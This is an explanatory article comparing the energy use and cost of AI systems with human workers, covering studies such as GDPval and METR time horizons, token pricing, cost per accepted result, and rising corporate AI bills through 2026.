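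Other critics objected to the comparison itself. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist at the Indian software company Zoho, wrote that he did not want technology equated with human beings. Wong argued in The Atlantic that to "train a human" is to live a life, which includes struggling, failing and wandering in search of beauty, and that it is sad to put AI products on the same level.

In Altman's defense, measuring the energy a person uses on a job doesn't imply anything about that person's value. Physiologists measure the energy people use to dig or cycle without demeaning them. Altman's preferred comparison, between the energy a person and an AI each use to answer a question, doesn't depend on any view of human purpose.

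Counting the 20 years of food a person eats while growing up as energy used for training is harder to defend, because it assumes that the purpose of childhood is to produce a worker. If people grow up and eat for their own sake, that food is part of what an economy exists to provide and shouldn't be counted as an input to a page of text. Excluding it leads back to Altman's own proposal to count only the energy used to produce answers, so he and his critics could agree on the arithmetic but still disagree sharply about how he put it.

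### Studies that compare people with AI

The best-known direct comparison measured carbon emissions instead of energy. Tomlinson and colleagues compared ChatGPT and BLOOM, an open-weight language model, with people writing a 250-word page. They assumed that a person writes 300 words an hour, a figure attributed to Mark Twain, and counted an average resident's entire carbon footprint for the time spent writing. An American emits about 15 tonnes a year, or 1.7 kg an hour, so they attributed 1,400 grams to a page written by an American and 180 grams to one written by a resident of India.

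For ChatGPT, the paper used an informal estimate of 0.38 grams per query and added 1.84 grams for training, assuming that OpenAI retrained the model every month. It concluded that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less per page than a person. The exact ratios are unreliable. The paper says ChatGPT emits 1,100 times less than an American, but its own figures of 1,400 grams per page and 2.2 grams per query give a ratio of about 640.

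The study estimated emissions from illustration in a similar way. A typical fee of $200 and an hourly rate of $62.50 implied 3.2 hours of work per picture, during which an American illustrator emitted about 5,500 grams of CO2 equivalent. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney emitted about 2 grams per image. Across the study's comparisons, human illustrators emitted 310 to 2,900 times as much as the image generators.

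Nearly all of the human total comes from the rest of the person's life, including driving, heating and shopping. By the same standard, the 95 Wh billing run emits about 32 grams on the average American grid, as much as an American's whole footprint in a little over a minute. The run uses as much energy as the human body does in 57 minutes. Tomlinson and colleagues also made a narrower, sounder comparison, in which the writer's laptop emits 27 grams while the page is being written, 12 times as much as the query.

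When the preprint appeared in 2023, VentureBeat's *How much energy does AI use compared to humans?* reported that AI researchers were debating how to account for the interactions between climate, society and technology. According to the paper, cheap AI writing may lead to more prompts and costlier models, and the time people save may also have environmental costs. Tomlinson told UC Irvine (2023), his university, that the comparison depends on what AI replaces: "If you compare it to a word processor, it's a train wreck." A person who would have written the page anyway, and asks a chatbot only to polish it, adds the chatbot's energy use to their own.

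Ren and colleagues, who included three of the same researchers, repeated the comparison for energy use with more cautious assumptions. They estimated that Llama 3 70B needs about 20 Wh to write 500 words. For a person, they counted only an average share of home electricity over the hour and 40 minutes the task takes. That came to 850 Wh for an American, 44 times the model's use, and 66 Wh for an Indian, 3.4 times the model's use. They left out the energy used to train the model and educate the person.

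Their 20 Wh estimate is very high by current standards. At the chat rate of about 2 joules per token, the same 500 words take 0.4 Wh. The table keeps the task and writing speed fixed and changes only what counts as the person's energy.

| What counts for the person | Energy for 500 words (Wh) | Ratio to AI at 20 Wh | Ratio to AI at 0.4 Wh |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Brain | 33 | 1.7 | 83 |
| Home electricity, India | 66 | 3.4 | 170 |
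| Whole body | 167 | 8.5 | 420 |
| Home electricity, United States | 850 | 44 | 2,100 |
| All energy use, United States | 16,800 | 860 | 42,000 |

The choice of boundary alone changes the result by a factor of 500, much more than any disagreement about the model's efficiency. The last row favors AI because it counts fuel for the human but electricity for AI. Counting fuel for both, with a power station that is 40% efficient, reduces the 860 to about 340.

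Energy estimates for AI usually leave out more than those for people. Of the 132 AI estimates in *TokWatt*, only one fully counts idle machines, and none of those that give a figure per task include the energy used to make the hardware. Ren and colleagues allowed for manufacturing by doubling the model's carbon emissions, whereas Tomlinson and colleagues had found its contribution negligible. Doubling hardly matters when a person's footprint is hundreds of times a chatbot's, but it could easily change which is lower when a programmer and an AI agent have similar footprints.

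Both studies also assume that the AI's page is good enough. *Token Arena* avoids that assumption by dividing the energy used per attempt by the share of attempts that succeed.

If the billing agent succeeds half the time, each working fix takes an average of two attempts and uses 190 Wh. If a programmer also spends half an hour checking each attempt, the two checks add 100 Wh of body energy. The agent then has to replace 2.9 hours of human work, up from 57 minutes, to break even with the energy a person's body uses.

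For office work, the comparison also depends on how often AI succeeds. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports how many hours of human work an AI system delivers per megajoule of energy, and how often its work was at least as good as a person's. A megajoule (278 Wh) powers a human body for 2.8 hours or a brain for 13.9. Among 21 of the occupations in the paper, AI used less energy than the body in 12 and less than the brain in two, general managers (24.7 hours per megajoule) and mechanical engineers (17.9). It used more energy than the body in the other nine, including lawyers (1.5), financial managers (0.33) and supervisors of office staff (0.18).

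In all seven occupations where the AI's work matched or beat a person's at least 80% of the time, the AI used less energy than the person's body would have. In the 14 where it succeeded less often, it used less energy in only five. With five tasks per occupation, the result for any single job could easily be due to chance, but the overall pattern makes sense, since a failed attempt uses electricity and still leaves the person with the work to do.

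## When is AI cheaper than paying a person for the same work?

AI is cheaper than a person when the tokens and human checking behind one usable result cost less than the person's own time on the job. AI already seems cheaper for many well-specified jobs on a computer, including a good deal of programming. It stops being cheaper when the agent fails too often, or when checking its work takes nearly as long as doing the work. Energy makes little difference to the comparison. In the billing-system example, the electricity for a run costs about one cent, while the tokens cost about a dollar.

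### What the price of a token pays for

The one-cent figure assumes that a data center pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for the run's 95 Wh. The one-dollar figure comes from the price list for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful of three models that OpenAI launched together in July 2026. From 21 August, Sol cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), a notice from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. OpenAI discounts cached input by 90% and charges 25% extra for fresh input that goes into the cache, according to the terms Willison quotes. The run's 49,000 fresh tokens therefore cost 25 cents, its 1.2 million cached tokens 48 cents and its 15,000 output tokens 30 cents, a total of $1.03.

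Most of the other 99% goes on chips, buildings, staff, research and whatever profit is left. According to Podcast Digest's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*, a summary of an interview, Friar has accepted a rule of thumb that a gigawatt of computing capacity brings in about $10 billion of revenue. One of the interview's hosts put the full cost of building that gigawatt at about $50 billion. Spread over five years, that is $10 billion a year, and over ten years it is $5 billion. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost about $0.9 billion at 10 cents each, so building the capacity costs roughly six to eleven times as much as the electricity. If the revenue figure is annual, the building cost spread over five years uses up all the revenue, leaving nothing to pay researchers.

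Electricity is 9% of revenue here but 1% of the price of the billing run, probably because the same gigawatt also powers model training and use by people who pay nothing.

Altman's argument linking energy to price is about the long run. In June 2025 he wrote that once machines build data centers, the cost of intelligence "should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity", according to Big Technology's *The Token Reckoning is Here and It’s Not What You Think* (2026). At Sol's prices, the billing run would have to become about 100 times cheaper to come near the cost of its electricity.

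### How far prices have fallen

The most useful measure of falling AI prices tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score on a given test, which holds ability fixed. On that measure, the price per token fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* summarizes Epoch AI's data as a tenfold fall per year at low levels of quality and up to a thousandfold at high ones. Scarcity probably explains part of the most extreme falls. When only one new model can reach a score, its developer can charge a great deal, and the price collapses once rivals catch up.

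Price per token can mislead if newer models write more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *The Price of Progress* by measuring the cost of running a whole test. They estimated that the cost of reaching a given score falls five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold fall per year to better algorithms. Altman's rule of thumb, quoted in the newsletter The AI Corner, is that a given level of intelligence gets about ten times cheaper each year, which is at the top of their five- to tenfold range.

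The fall looks slower when ability isn't held fixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models (a fall of about 47% a year) and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones (about 36% a year). It also reports a 600-fold fall between 2020 and 2026. Halving every 1.10 years would produce only about a 44-fold fall in six years, so presumably much of the 600-fold fall comes from buyers being able to switch to cheaper kinds of model.

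OpenAI's 2026 price cuts were unusually quick. On 30 July, the company lowered the price of Luna, its smallest GPT-5.6 model, by 80% and the price of Terra, the mid-range model, by 20% (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). It cut Sol's price in August. The table applies each price to the billing run.

| Model | Input/output price per million tokens at launch | After the cut | Billing run at launch | Billing run after the cut |
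|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 | $1.36 | $1.03 |
| Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | $0.68 | $0.54 |
| Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.27 | $0.05 |

The last two columns assume that all three models need the same number of tokens, which makes the small ones look cheaper than they are if they take more steps or fail more often. In the same announcement, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that Luna matches models that were among the best a year earlier, at about 6% of the cost per task. That would be a 17-fold fall in cost in a year. The estimate comes from the company selling the model, but it does measure cost per task rather than per token.

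Prices kept falling in the autumn. *AI agents* (2026), eChai Ventures' reading list for start-up founders, cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September, nearly matches the larger GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. GPT-6.1 Sol costs 10 cents per million cached tokens, a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's price after its August cut. At that rate, the cached part of the billing run would cost 12 cents instead of 48. The same list describes Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, as about 75% cheaper to run than Haiku 4.5.

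A customer who always buys the newest and best model benefits much less from falling prices. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) charted the list prices of leading models and found that Google's had tripled each year, while those of OpenAI's flagship had fallen and then risen again. Matching last year's best model gets cheaper, but this year's best model costs as much as last year's did, or more.

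### Do the prices cover OpenAI's costs?

If OpenAI sells tokens at a loss, AI that is cheaper than a worker at today's prices could become more expensive than one when the discounts end. OpenAI has not published what it costs to produce a million tokens, so outsiders have to infer it.

The efficiency gains OpenAI has reported seem to explain only part of its 80% cut to Luna's price. OpenAI says that Sol helped rewrite the software that serves its models, which lowered serving costs by 20%, and that Sol's experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. If those savings are separate and apply equally to Luna, together they justify a cut of about 30%. OpenAI also credits better routing, for which it gives no figure, and better context management, which helped Sol use a sixth as many output tokens on the public tasks of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Using fewer tokens makes a task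 cheaper, but it doesn't by itself explain a lower price per token. The cut came only three weeks after launch, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed out, when cheap Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. Costs rarely fall that far in three weeks, so either the launch price had a wide margin or the new one has a thin margin, and it's impossible to tell which from the price list. AWS called Sol's August price promotional and promised it only until 21 November, which also suggests a commercial decision as much as a technical one.

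On 29 October 2026, Altman discussed pricing with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The episode page, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), lists a final chapter called "Token pricing is fake". A Chinese write-up of the conversation, *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (虎嗅, 2026), describes a complaint about the token as a unit of billing, rather than the admission of selling below cost that the chapter title might suggest. OpenAI had planned to charge a single price per task for its next generation of models, but customers objected strongly. They preferred to pay by the token, even if padded answers made that more expensive, because they could not see what made up a bundled price.

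The customers had a point, because a buyer can count tokens, while a price per task depends on what the seller thinks the task is worth. But a buyer who pays by the token also pays for every failed attempt.

### The cost of an accepted result

Suppose a company uses an agent for a job, a person checks the result, and the agent tries again whenever the check fails. On average:

cost per accepted result = (tokens × price per token + checking time × wage) ÷ success rate

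The part in parentheses is the cost of one attempt. Dividing it by the success rate adds the cost of the failed attempts. The formula assumes the check catches every failure and a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt.

Suppose a job would take a programmer two hours at $60 an hour, or $120. Each attempt by an AI agent uses $5.20 of tokens and takes the programmer 30 minutes to check, which adds $30, for a total of $35.20. If half the attempts succeed, an accepted result costs $70.40 on average, and the agent saves about 40%. If a quarter succeed, it costs $140.80, which is more than paying the programmer to do the job. The agent breaks even at a success rate of about 29% ($35.20 divided by $120).

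Tokens make up 15% of the cost of an attempt. Cutting their price by 80%, as OpenAI did with Luna, would lower the cost at 50% success from $70.40 to $62.08, while halving the checking time would lower it to $40.40. For the same reason, the doubt about OpenAI's margins matters less here than it might seem. If the true cost of the tokens were three times their price, an accepted result would cost $91.20, still less than $120.

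Retries often aren't independent. An agent that gets a billing system wrong once may get it wrong every time. In the worst case, it always succeeds at half of the jobs and never at the rest, so retrying is pointless. The company can then let the agent try each job once and give the failures to the programmer. At 50% success this costs $35.20 plus half of $120, or $95.20 per job, and at 25% it costs $125.20. The break-even point is still 29%, but the possible savings and losses are smaller.

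Poor checking is more dangerous because it makes AI look cheaper. If the agent succeeds half the time and the reviewer misses a fifth of the failures, the company accepts 60% of attempts and the cost per accepted result falls to $58.67, but one in six of those results is wrong. If a wrong result costs $400 to repair later, the average rises to about $125, more than the programmer's $120. Programmers make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would add the cost of repairing those to the $120.

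OpenAI asks customers to look at the cost of a successful outcome. Anthropic's head of financial services, Jonathan Pelosi, also called the cost of completing a task a better measure than the cost of tokens, according to 张's *OpenAI、Anthropic推出新指标*, published on a Chinese financial news site. The reasoning is sound, but it also suits both companies, because Meta and SpaceX were charging less for tokens at the time.

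Some sellers now take on part of the risk of failure. OpenAI has let some major customers pay only when its AI succeeds at tasks such as handling customer support, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. 许 reported in *AI将转向“按结果付费”？* that Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, expects businesses to stop managing tokens and pay for outcomes instead. In the example, at 50% success, OpenAI would have to charge at least $10.40 per result to recover the price of its tokens. The customer would still pay $60 for an hour of checking, bringing the total to $70.40.

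### Tests on whole pieces of work

OpenAI researchers made almost exactly this calculation in *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025). They collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. Each task was to produce a real piece of office work, such as a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the AI's version with a human professional's, without knowing which was which.

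A task took a professional 404 minutes on average, worth $361 in pay. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, was about 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper, counting only the time and cost of running it. But graders judged its work as good as the professional's, or better, only about 39% of the time, and an expert took 109 minutes, or $86, to review a result. If the expert reviews each attempt and has the model retry until one is good enough, AI is only 1.63 times cheaper. If the expert allows one attempt and does the job personally when it fails, AI is only 1.18 times cheaper. The older GPT-4o succeeded only about one time in eight, so repeated attempts nearly doubled the cost of the work.

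The success rate has since risen a great deal. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 in 83.0% in March 2026. At 83%, with the other figures unchanged, an accepted result costs about $105, which makes AI 3.5 times cheaper than the professional. Even a model that never failed would be only 4.2 times cheaper, because each result would still need the $86 review. Saving more would require checking results faster or trusting the model enough to skip the check.

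The results of *GDPval* may not apply fully to jobs where finding out what the client wants is a large part of the work, as is often the case, because each task came with complete instructions and files. However, the success rate may understate how often AI's work is usable, since a result that loses to an expert's may still be good enough.

AI did much worse on freelance projects in a test from the same autumn. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken 28.9 hours and cost $633. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of projects. At that rate, trying AI first on the median project, which cost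 $200, saves money only if running and checking the attempt costs less than $5, which is too little to pay someone to check a finished animation or a set of building plans.

Both tests are fair, but they measure different work. The *GDPval* tasks mostly involved producing documents and were about a quarter as long as the freelance projects, many of which required the agent to judge pictures, sound or moving objects. The 2.5% figure also dates from October 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

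### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures that improvement for software. It records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

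A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, and those tasks have answers that a computer can check, so the figure doesn't mean the model can take over 27 hours of any programmer's week. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be too poorly organized or documented for a colleague to accept. In the cost formula, work judged as a whole therefore has a lower success rate and a longer checking time.

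Task length matters so much because errors accumulate. In *Agent Economics*, Stakenborg (2026) combined real inference costs with a reliability model that assumes an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each part of a task that would take a person an hour. Under that assumption, the agent's success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, called the half-life. A person's cost rises in proportion to the task's length, while the agent's cost per success rises exponentially, so beyond some length the person is cheaper.

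Suppose, as in the two-hour job, that for every hour a person would need, tokens cost $2.60 and checking takes 15 minutes. If the agent has a half-life of two hours, it is cheaper than the programmer for tasks of up to about 3.5 hours. Free tokens would raise that limit only to 4 hours, while doubling the half-life would raise it to 7.1 hours. On these assumptions, better reliability does far more to make AI cheaper than a person than any cut in token prices.

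Companies can also get around the limit by dividing the work. An agent attempting an eight-hour job all at once would succeed one time in 16 and cost $2,253 per success, compared with $480 for the programmer. If the programmer checks the work after every two-hour part and has the agent repeat only the parts that fail, the same job costs about $282. Using agents cheaply probably depends largely on finding places where a person or a test can catch mistakes early.

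### Do longer tasks cost more per hour?

Longer tasks could also cost more because the agent uses more tokens for each hour of human work it replaces. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord looked for this in a 2025 METR chart, which showed the horizon each model reached as METR raised the spending limit per task. He divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly rate and compared it with $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

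At their most economical, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3). They cost far more near the limits of their ability. GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially at the frontier, so agents might become able to do a task long before they were economical to use. He cautioned that the cost estimates for OpenAI's models could be several times too high, because METR had based their prices on those of the older, expensive o1.

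A second reason to think the top figures are too high is that Ord's chart uses the budget METR allowed for each task. A model's horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks, so to reach a two-hour horizon, it may need a budget large enough for some four-hour tasks. Dividing that budget by two hours overstates the hourly cost of the shorter tasks. Individual runs in METR's data, priced at public rates, were much cheaper. Successful runs on tasks near a model's horizon typically cost about 3% of what a person would have charged, with no upward trend from one model to the next. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Successful runs tend to be the easier ones, so 3% is probably too low for an average attempt, but the true figure would have to be more than ten times higher for tokens to cost nearly as much as a programmer.

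Ord's concern seems better founded for work that no model could do before. Altman told Collison that OpenAI spent about $10 million on computing for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and hundreds of millions on mathematics overall, according to 虎嗅. He expected that within a year OpenAI could repeat the proof for a hundredth of the cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* similarly answers Ord's broader argument about the expense of running models by arguing that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly after a model first reaches it. A company can therefore avoid most of the early premium by waiting. It can also limit its loss in advance because, as Altman pointed out, a user can tell an agent to do the best it can within a fixed budget.

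### The 23% figure from 2024

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024), an MIT study, covered only computer vision, meaning tasks that a machine could do by analyzing images, such as inspecting products for defects. It estimated that automation would pay for itself on tasks that account for 23% of the wages workers earn for vision work. Vision work earned about 1.6% of American wages outside farming, so the tasks worth automating made up about 0.4% of those wages. Articles on whether AI is cheaper than people still miscite the study as having found that AI could economically replace workers in only 23% of jobs.

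Their example was a small bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6% of the time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop and maintain. The system would have needed training on labeled images of that bakery's ingredients. In 2026 a general model can examine a photograph for a fraction of a cent without special training, so the 23% figure applies to an earlier technology and is of little use for judging language models.

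The bakery does show that the formula for an accepted result leaves out the cost of setup. Somebody has to connect an agent to the company's systems, write its instructions and decide what it may change. If that costs $10,000 in the billing example, and each job then saves $49.60, the company needs about 200 such jobs to recover it. A bank with thousands of similar repairs would easily recover the $10,000, but a shop with a dozen would lose most of it.

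### More code, but not as much more software

Even when AI makes code cheaper to write, the cost of finished software may not fall as much. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose managers had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which is good evidence that the extra changes weren't simply careless. But pull requests were also what the managers could count, and a developer can raise that count by splitting one large change into two small ones.

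Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed the work further, until it reached users. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity*. If the two figures describe the same developers, each release now involves more than twice as much coding activity as before. Downloads did not rise proportionally. Some of the extra activity may have improved the software rather than produced more of it, although better software would probably attract some downloads.

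The startup EntelligenceAI estimates that only 18 cents of each dollar companies spend on AI turns into shipped product, while the rest goes to fixing bugs, reworking code and review, Big Technology reported. Human programmers also spend much of their paid time on fixing and reviewing, so the other 82 cents isn't all waste. But if the estimate is roughly right, a company pays for about $29 of tokens to get $5.20 worth into the finished product.

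Writing code is only part of making software. A team also has to decide what to build, agree on it with customers, review the changes, test them together and release them safely. If writing code takes a third of a team's time and AI reduces that to zero, the same people can finish at most 1.5 times as many releases, however cheap the tokens are.

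## Why did AI bills and electricity use rise while tokens got cheaper?

AI bills rose because companies increased their token use enough to outweigh the fall in price. Electricity use rose for much the same reason. The energy needed for any given task fell, but people gave AI more tasks and more demanding ones. Some teams now spend more on AI than on salaries. That doesn't contradict Altman's claim that AI will be cheaper than human coders, because total spending doesn't show how much work the AI did.

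### Bills larger than payroll

In April 2026, two months after Altman's briefing in New Delhi, Bryan Catanzaro of the chipmaker Nvidia said that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* quoted him and reported that Uber's chief technology officer had already used up his entire 2026 AI budget.

Rogelberg (2026), in *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee’*, treated Catanzaro's remark as a sign that AI costs companies more than human labor. But as PC Gamer's *AI workers are already 'far beyond the costs of the employees'* pointed out, Catanzaro didn't say whether he meant the total cost or the cost of an average worker's output. He much more likely meant the total, because he is vice president of applied deep learning, and researchers in that field need a great deal of computing to build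 and test AI models, even if they write all their code by hand. That total wouldn't show whether AI costs more than a person doing the same work.

A company can save money even when its bill for coding agents alone exceeds its programmers' payroll. Suppose ten programmers cost $2 million a year and their agents use $3 million of tokens. If the agents do work that would otherwise have taken 30 more programmers, the company pays $3 million instead of $6 million. But it loses money if the agents do the work of only ten, because hiring ten more programmers would have cost $2 million.

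A company can also get a high ratio by hiring very few people. Amos Bar-Joseph, chief executive of the start-up Swan AI, boasted on LinkedIn about his Anthropic bill and said he was "scaling with intelligence, not headcount". If this approach works, his AI bill may exceed his payroll because AI is cheaper than hiring.

Uber encouraged employees to use AI coding tools by ranking them on leaderboards, and by April it had spent the year's budget for those tools. The overrun mainly shows that Uber's forecast was wrong. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, later raised a bigger problem for Altman's claim that AI is cheaper than human labor. According to Big Technology, he said the spending was hard to justify because it wasn't leading directly to productivity. If Uber got little finished work for its money, each accepted result may have cost more than paying a programmer to produce it,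 but Macdonald gave no figures that would show whether it did.

By June, Altman was hearing similar complaints from his own customers. At an OpenAI event on 2 June, he said that cost had gone from "an issue that never came up" at the start of the year to "a huge issue", according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'*. He called it "kind of a meme" that a company had spent its entire 2026 budget in the first quarter. Cost came up second most often, after the wish for simpler AI workflows.

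To contradict Altman's claim, a company would have to compare the cost per accepted result when AI and people do the same kind of coding work, including setup and later repairs. Ideally, it would assign similar jobs at random, because managers might otherwise give AI agents the easy ones. Altman was making a forecast, so even if AI cost more for most coding work, the gap would have to last as prices fell and models improved.

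As of early December 2026, no company appears to have published such a comparison. The closest is probably OpenAI's *GDPval* test, which covered office work in general and found AI modestly cheaper once an expert had checked the results.

### The rebound effect

A bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. If the price falls by 90% and use rises twentyfold, the customer pays 0.1 × 20 = 2 times as much as before. With that price cut, the bill falls only if use rises less than tenfold.

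Economists use the term "rebound effect" for growth in use that offsets part or all of a saving. When the growth exceeds the saving, they call it the Jevons paradox. The name comes from William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that coal consumption had soared after James Watt's steam engine made coal use more efficient.

*Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a fall of more than 90% in the price of a token since 2023 and a doubling of spending on language models since late 2025. Because those periods differ, the figures don't show how much use rose. The article also cites figures from the consulting firm Bain that cover a single period. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the cost of a token halved while the number of tokens grew by 450%, to 5.5 times the earlier level, which implies that spending rose to 2.75 times what it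 had been.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called the pattern "Jevons paradox in action". That is probably only partly right, because the paradox covers only the extra use caused by the lower price. If halving the price had by itself multiplied use by 5.5, each 1% cut would have raised use by about 2.5%, which is a very strong response. Some of the growth must have come from models learning to do jobs that no AI on the market could do a year earlier. Bain's analysts also found that companies felt compelled to upgrade to newer models instead of saving money by keeping the old ones.

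If better models are driving much of the growth, bills could keep rising even if prices stopped falling. Keith Lee, a professor of AI and finance, told Rogelberg that the high cost of AI relative to labor is "a short-term mismatch". He sees a sign of a coming balance in a forecast by the research firm Gartner that running a very large model will become more than 90% cheaper over four years. That could well make each task cheaper than labor. But a 90% price cut would not lower the total bill if use rose tenfold, and Bain measured a 5.5-fold rise in one year.

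### More users, more tokens per task and waste

Part of the growth in use came from new customers. Major AI providers said that active users had tripled in a year while revenue had risen fivefold, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an April 2026 report by the International Energy Agency. Revenue per user therefore rose by about two thirds, even though tokens got cheaper.

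Agents probably account for much of that increase. At the August price of GPT-5.6 Sol, a 500-token chat answer costs about one cent and the billing-system run costs about a dollar. A customer who switches from chat to agents can pay 100 times as much per request. Even after a 90% price cut, the agent run would cost ten times as much as the chat answer did before the cut. The higher bill may be good value, since the agent repairs a billing system rather than just answering a question.

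Altman expects use per person to keep rising. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* reported that he told customers to prepare for "constant running proactive AI" within a year. Such a system starts work without waiting for a request, so its token use no longer depends on how much people type.

He also said that the heaviest user at OpenAI uses about 100 billion tokens a month, and that someone elsewhere uses even more. About six and a half years earlier, OpenAI's top user went through 100,000 a month, a millionth as many. A hundred billion tokens a month is nearly 39,000 a second, so most of them must pass between agents and their tools without anyone reading them.

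At Sol's August prices, 100 billion tokens in the billing run's mix would cost about $81,000. Tom's Hardware reported that the team of Peter Steinberger, who created the agent OpenClaw, spent $1.3 million on 603 billion tokens in a month. At that rate, 100 billion would cost about $216,000. Either sum is more than most programmers earn in a month, but it's impossible to say whether the money was well spent without knowing what the agents produced.

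Some of the tokens certainly produced nothing useful. In the spring of 2026, technology executives promoted "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, as a mark of a productive employee. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 of tokens, according to *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026). In May, weeks before he acknowledged the cost problem, Altman said he was "excited to see what will happen with tokenmaxxing startups".

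Some employees responded to the incentive by giving AI agents needless work. According to 龙, in *Token狂欢退潮后的企业现实*, a leaderboard at Meta called "Claudeconomics" tracked the company's 250 heaviest users, and some of them had agents do hours of pointless research to win titles such as "Token Legend". Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and one person used about 280 billion of them. Amazon employees also admitted to giving agents unnecessary tasks to keep their place in a ranking.

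But leaderboards probably explain little of the growth across the industry. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Meta provided 3% to 5% of Anthropic's customer revenue, according to 龙's summary of its work. Even if half of Meta's use was waste, it would have made up only about 2% of Anthropic's revenue.

SemiAnalysis also argued that the press had exaggerated how common runaway AI bills were. It cited data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. The top 1% of Ramp's customers spent about $90,000 per employee per year on AI, which is comparable to a salary. The top 10% spent about $7,300, and the median customer spent $136, which is less than a typical employee's pay for a day.

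### Company spending up to December 2026

Companies began to ration AI in earnest around June. Uber capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month and required approval for anything more. If a programmer's time costs $60 an hour, using the full allowance pays off only if it saves more than 25 hours a month, after time spent checking the AI's work. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta and AT&T were also capping use. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Amazon and Meta had dropped their leaderboards.

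Most of the more than 50 companies that spoke to SemiAnalysis had set hard limits on spending, but the limits varied widely. A large aerospace and defense manufacturer allowed $250 per person per month, and some heavy users spent it in the first four days. Workday and Stripe allowed about $2,000. One of the three biggest American airlines tied spending to revenue. A project expected to earn $10 million might get a total budget of $1 million, and the team would decide how much of that to spend on tokens. This method is better than a flat cap because the team has to weigh tokens against other ways of getting the work done.

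Companies also looked for cheaper models. A travel technology firm changed its employees' default model from Claude Opus to the cheaper Sonnet. Staff at a Dutch consumer-goods and health company wrote drafts with a Microsoft chatbot that didn't count toward their AI budget, and used Claude or Codex only for the final version. PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that such efforts could slow the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's price cuts in July and August followed within weeks.

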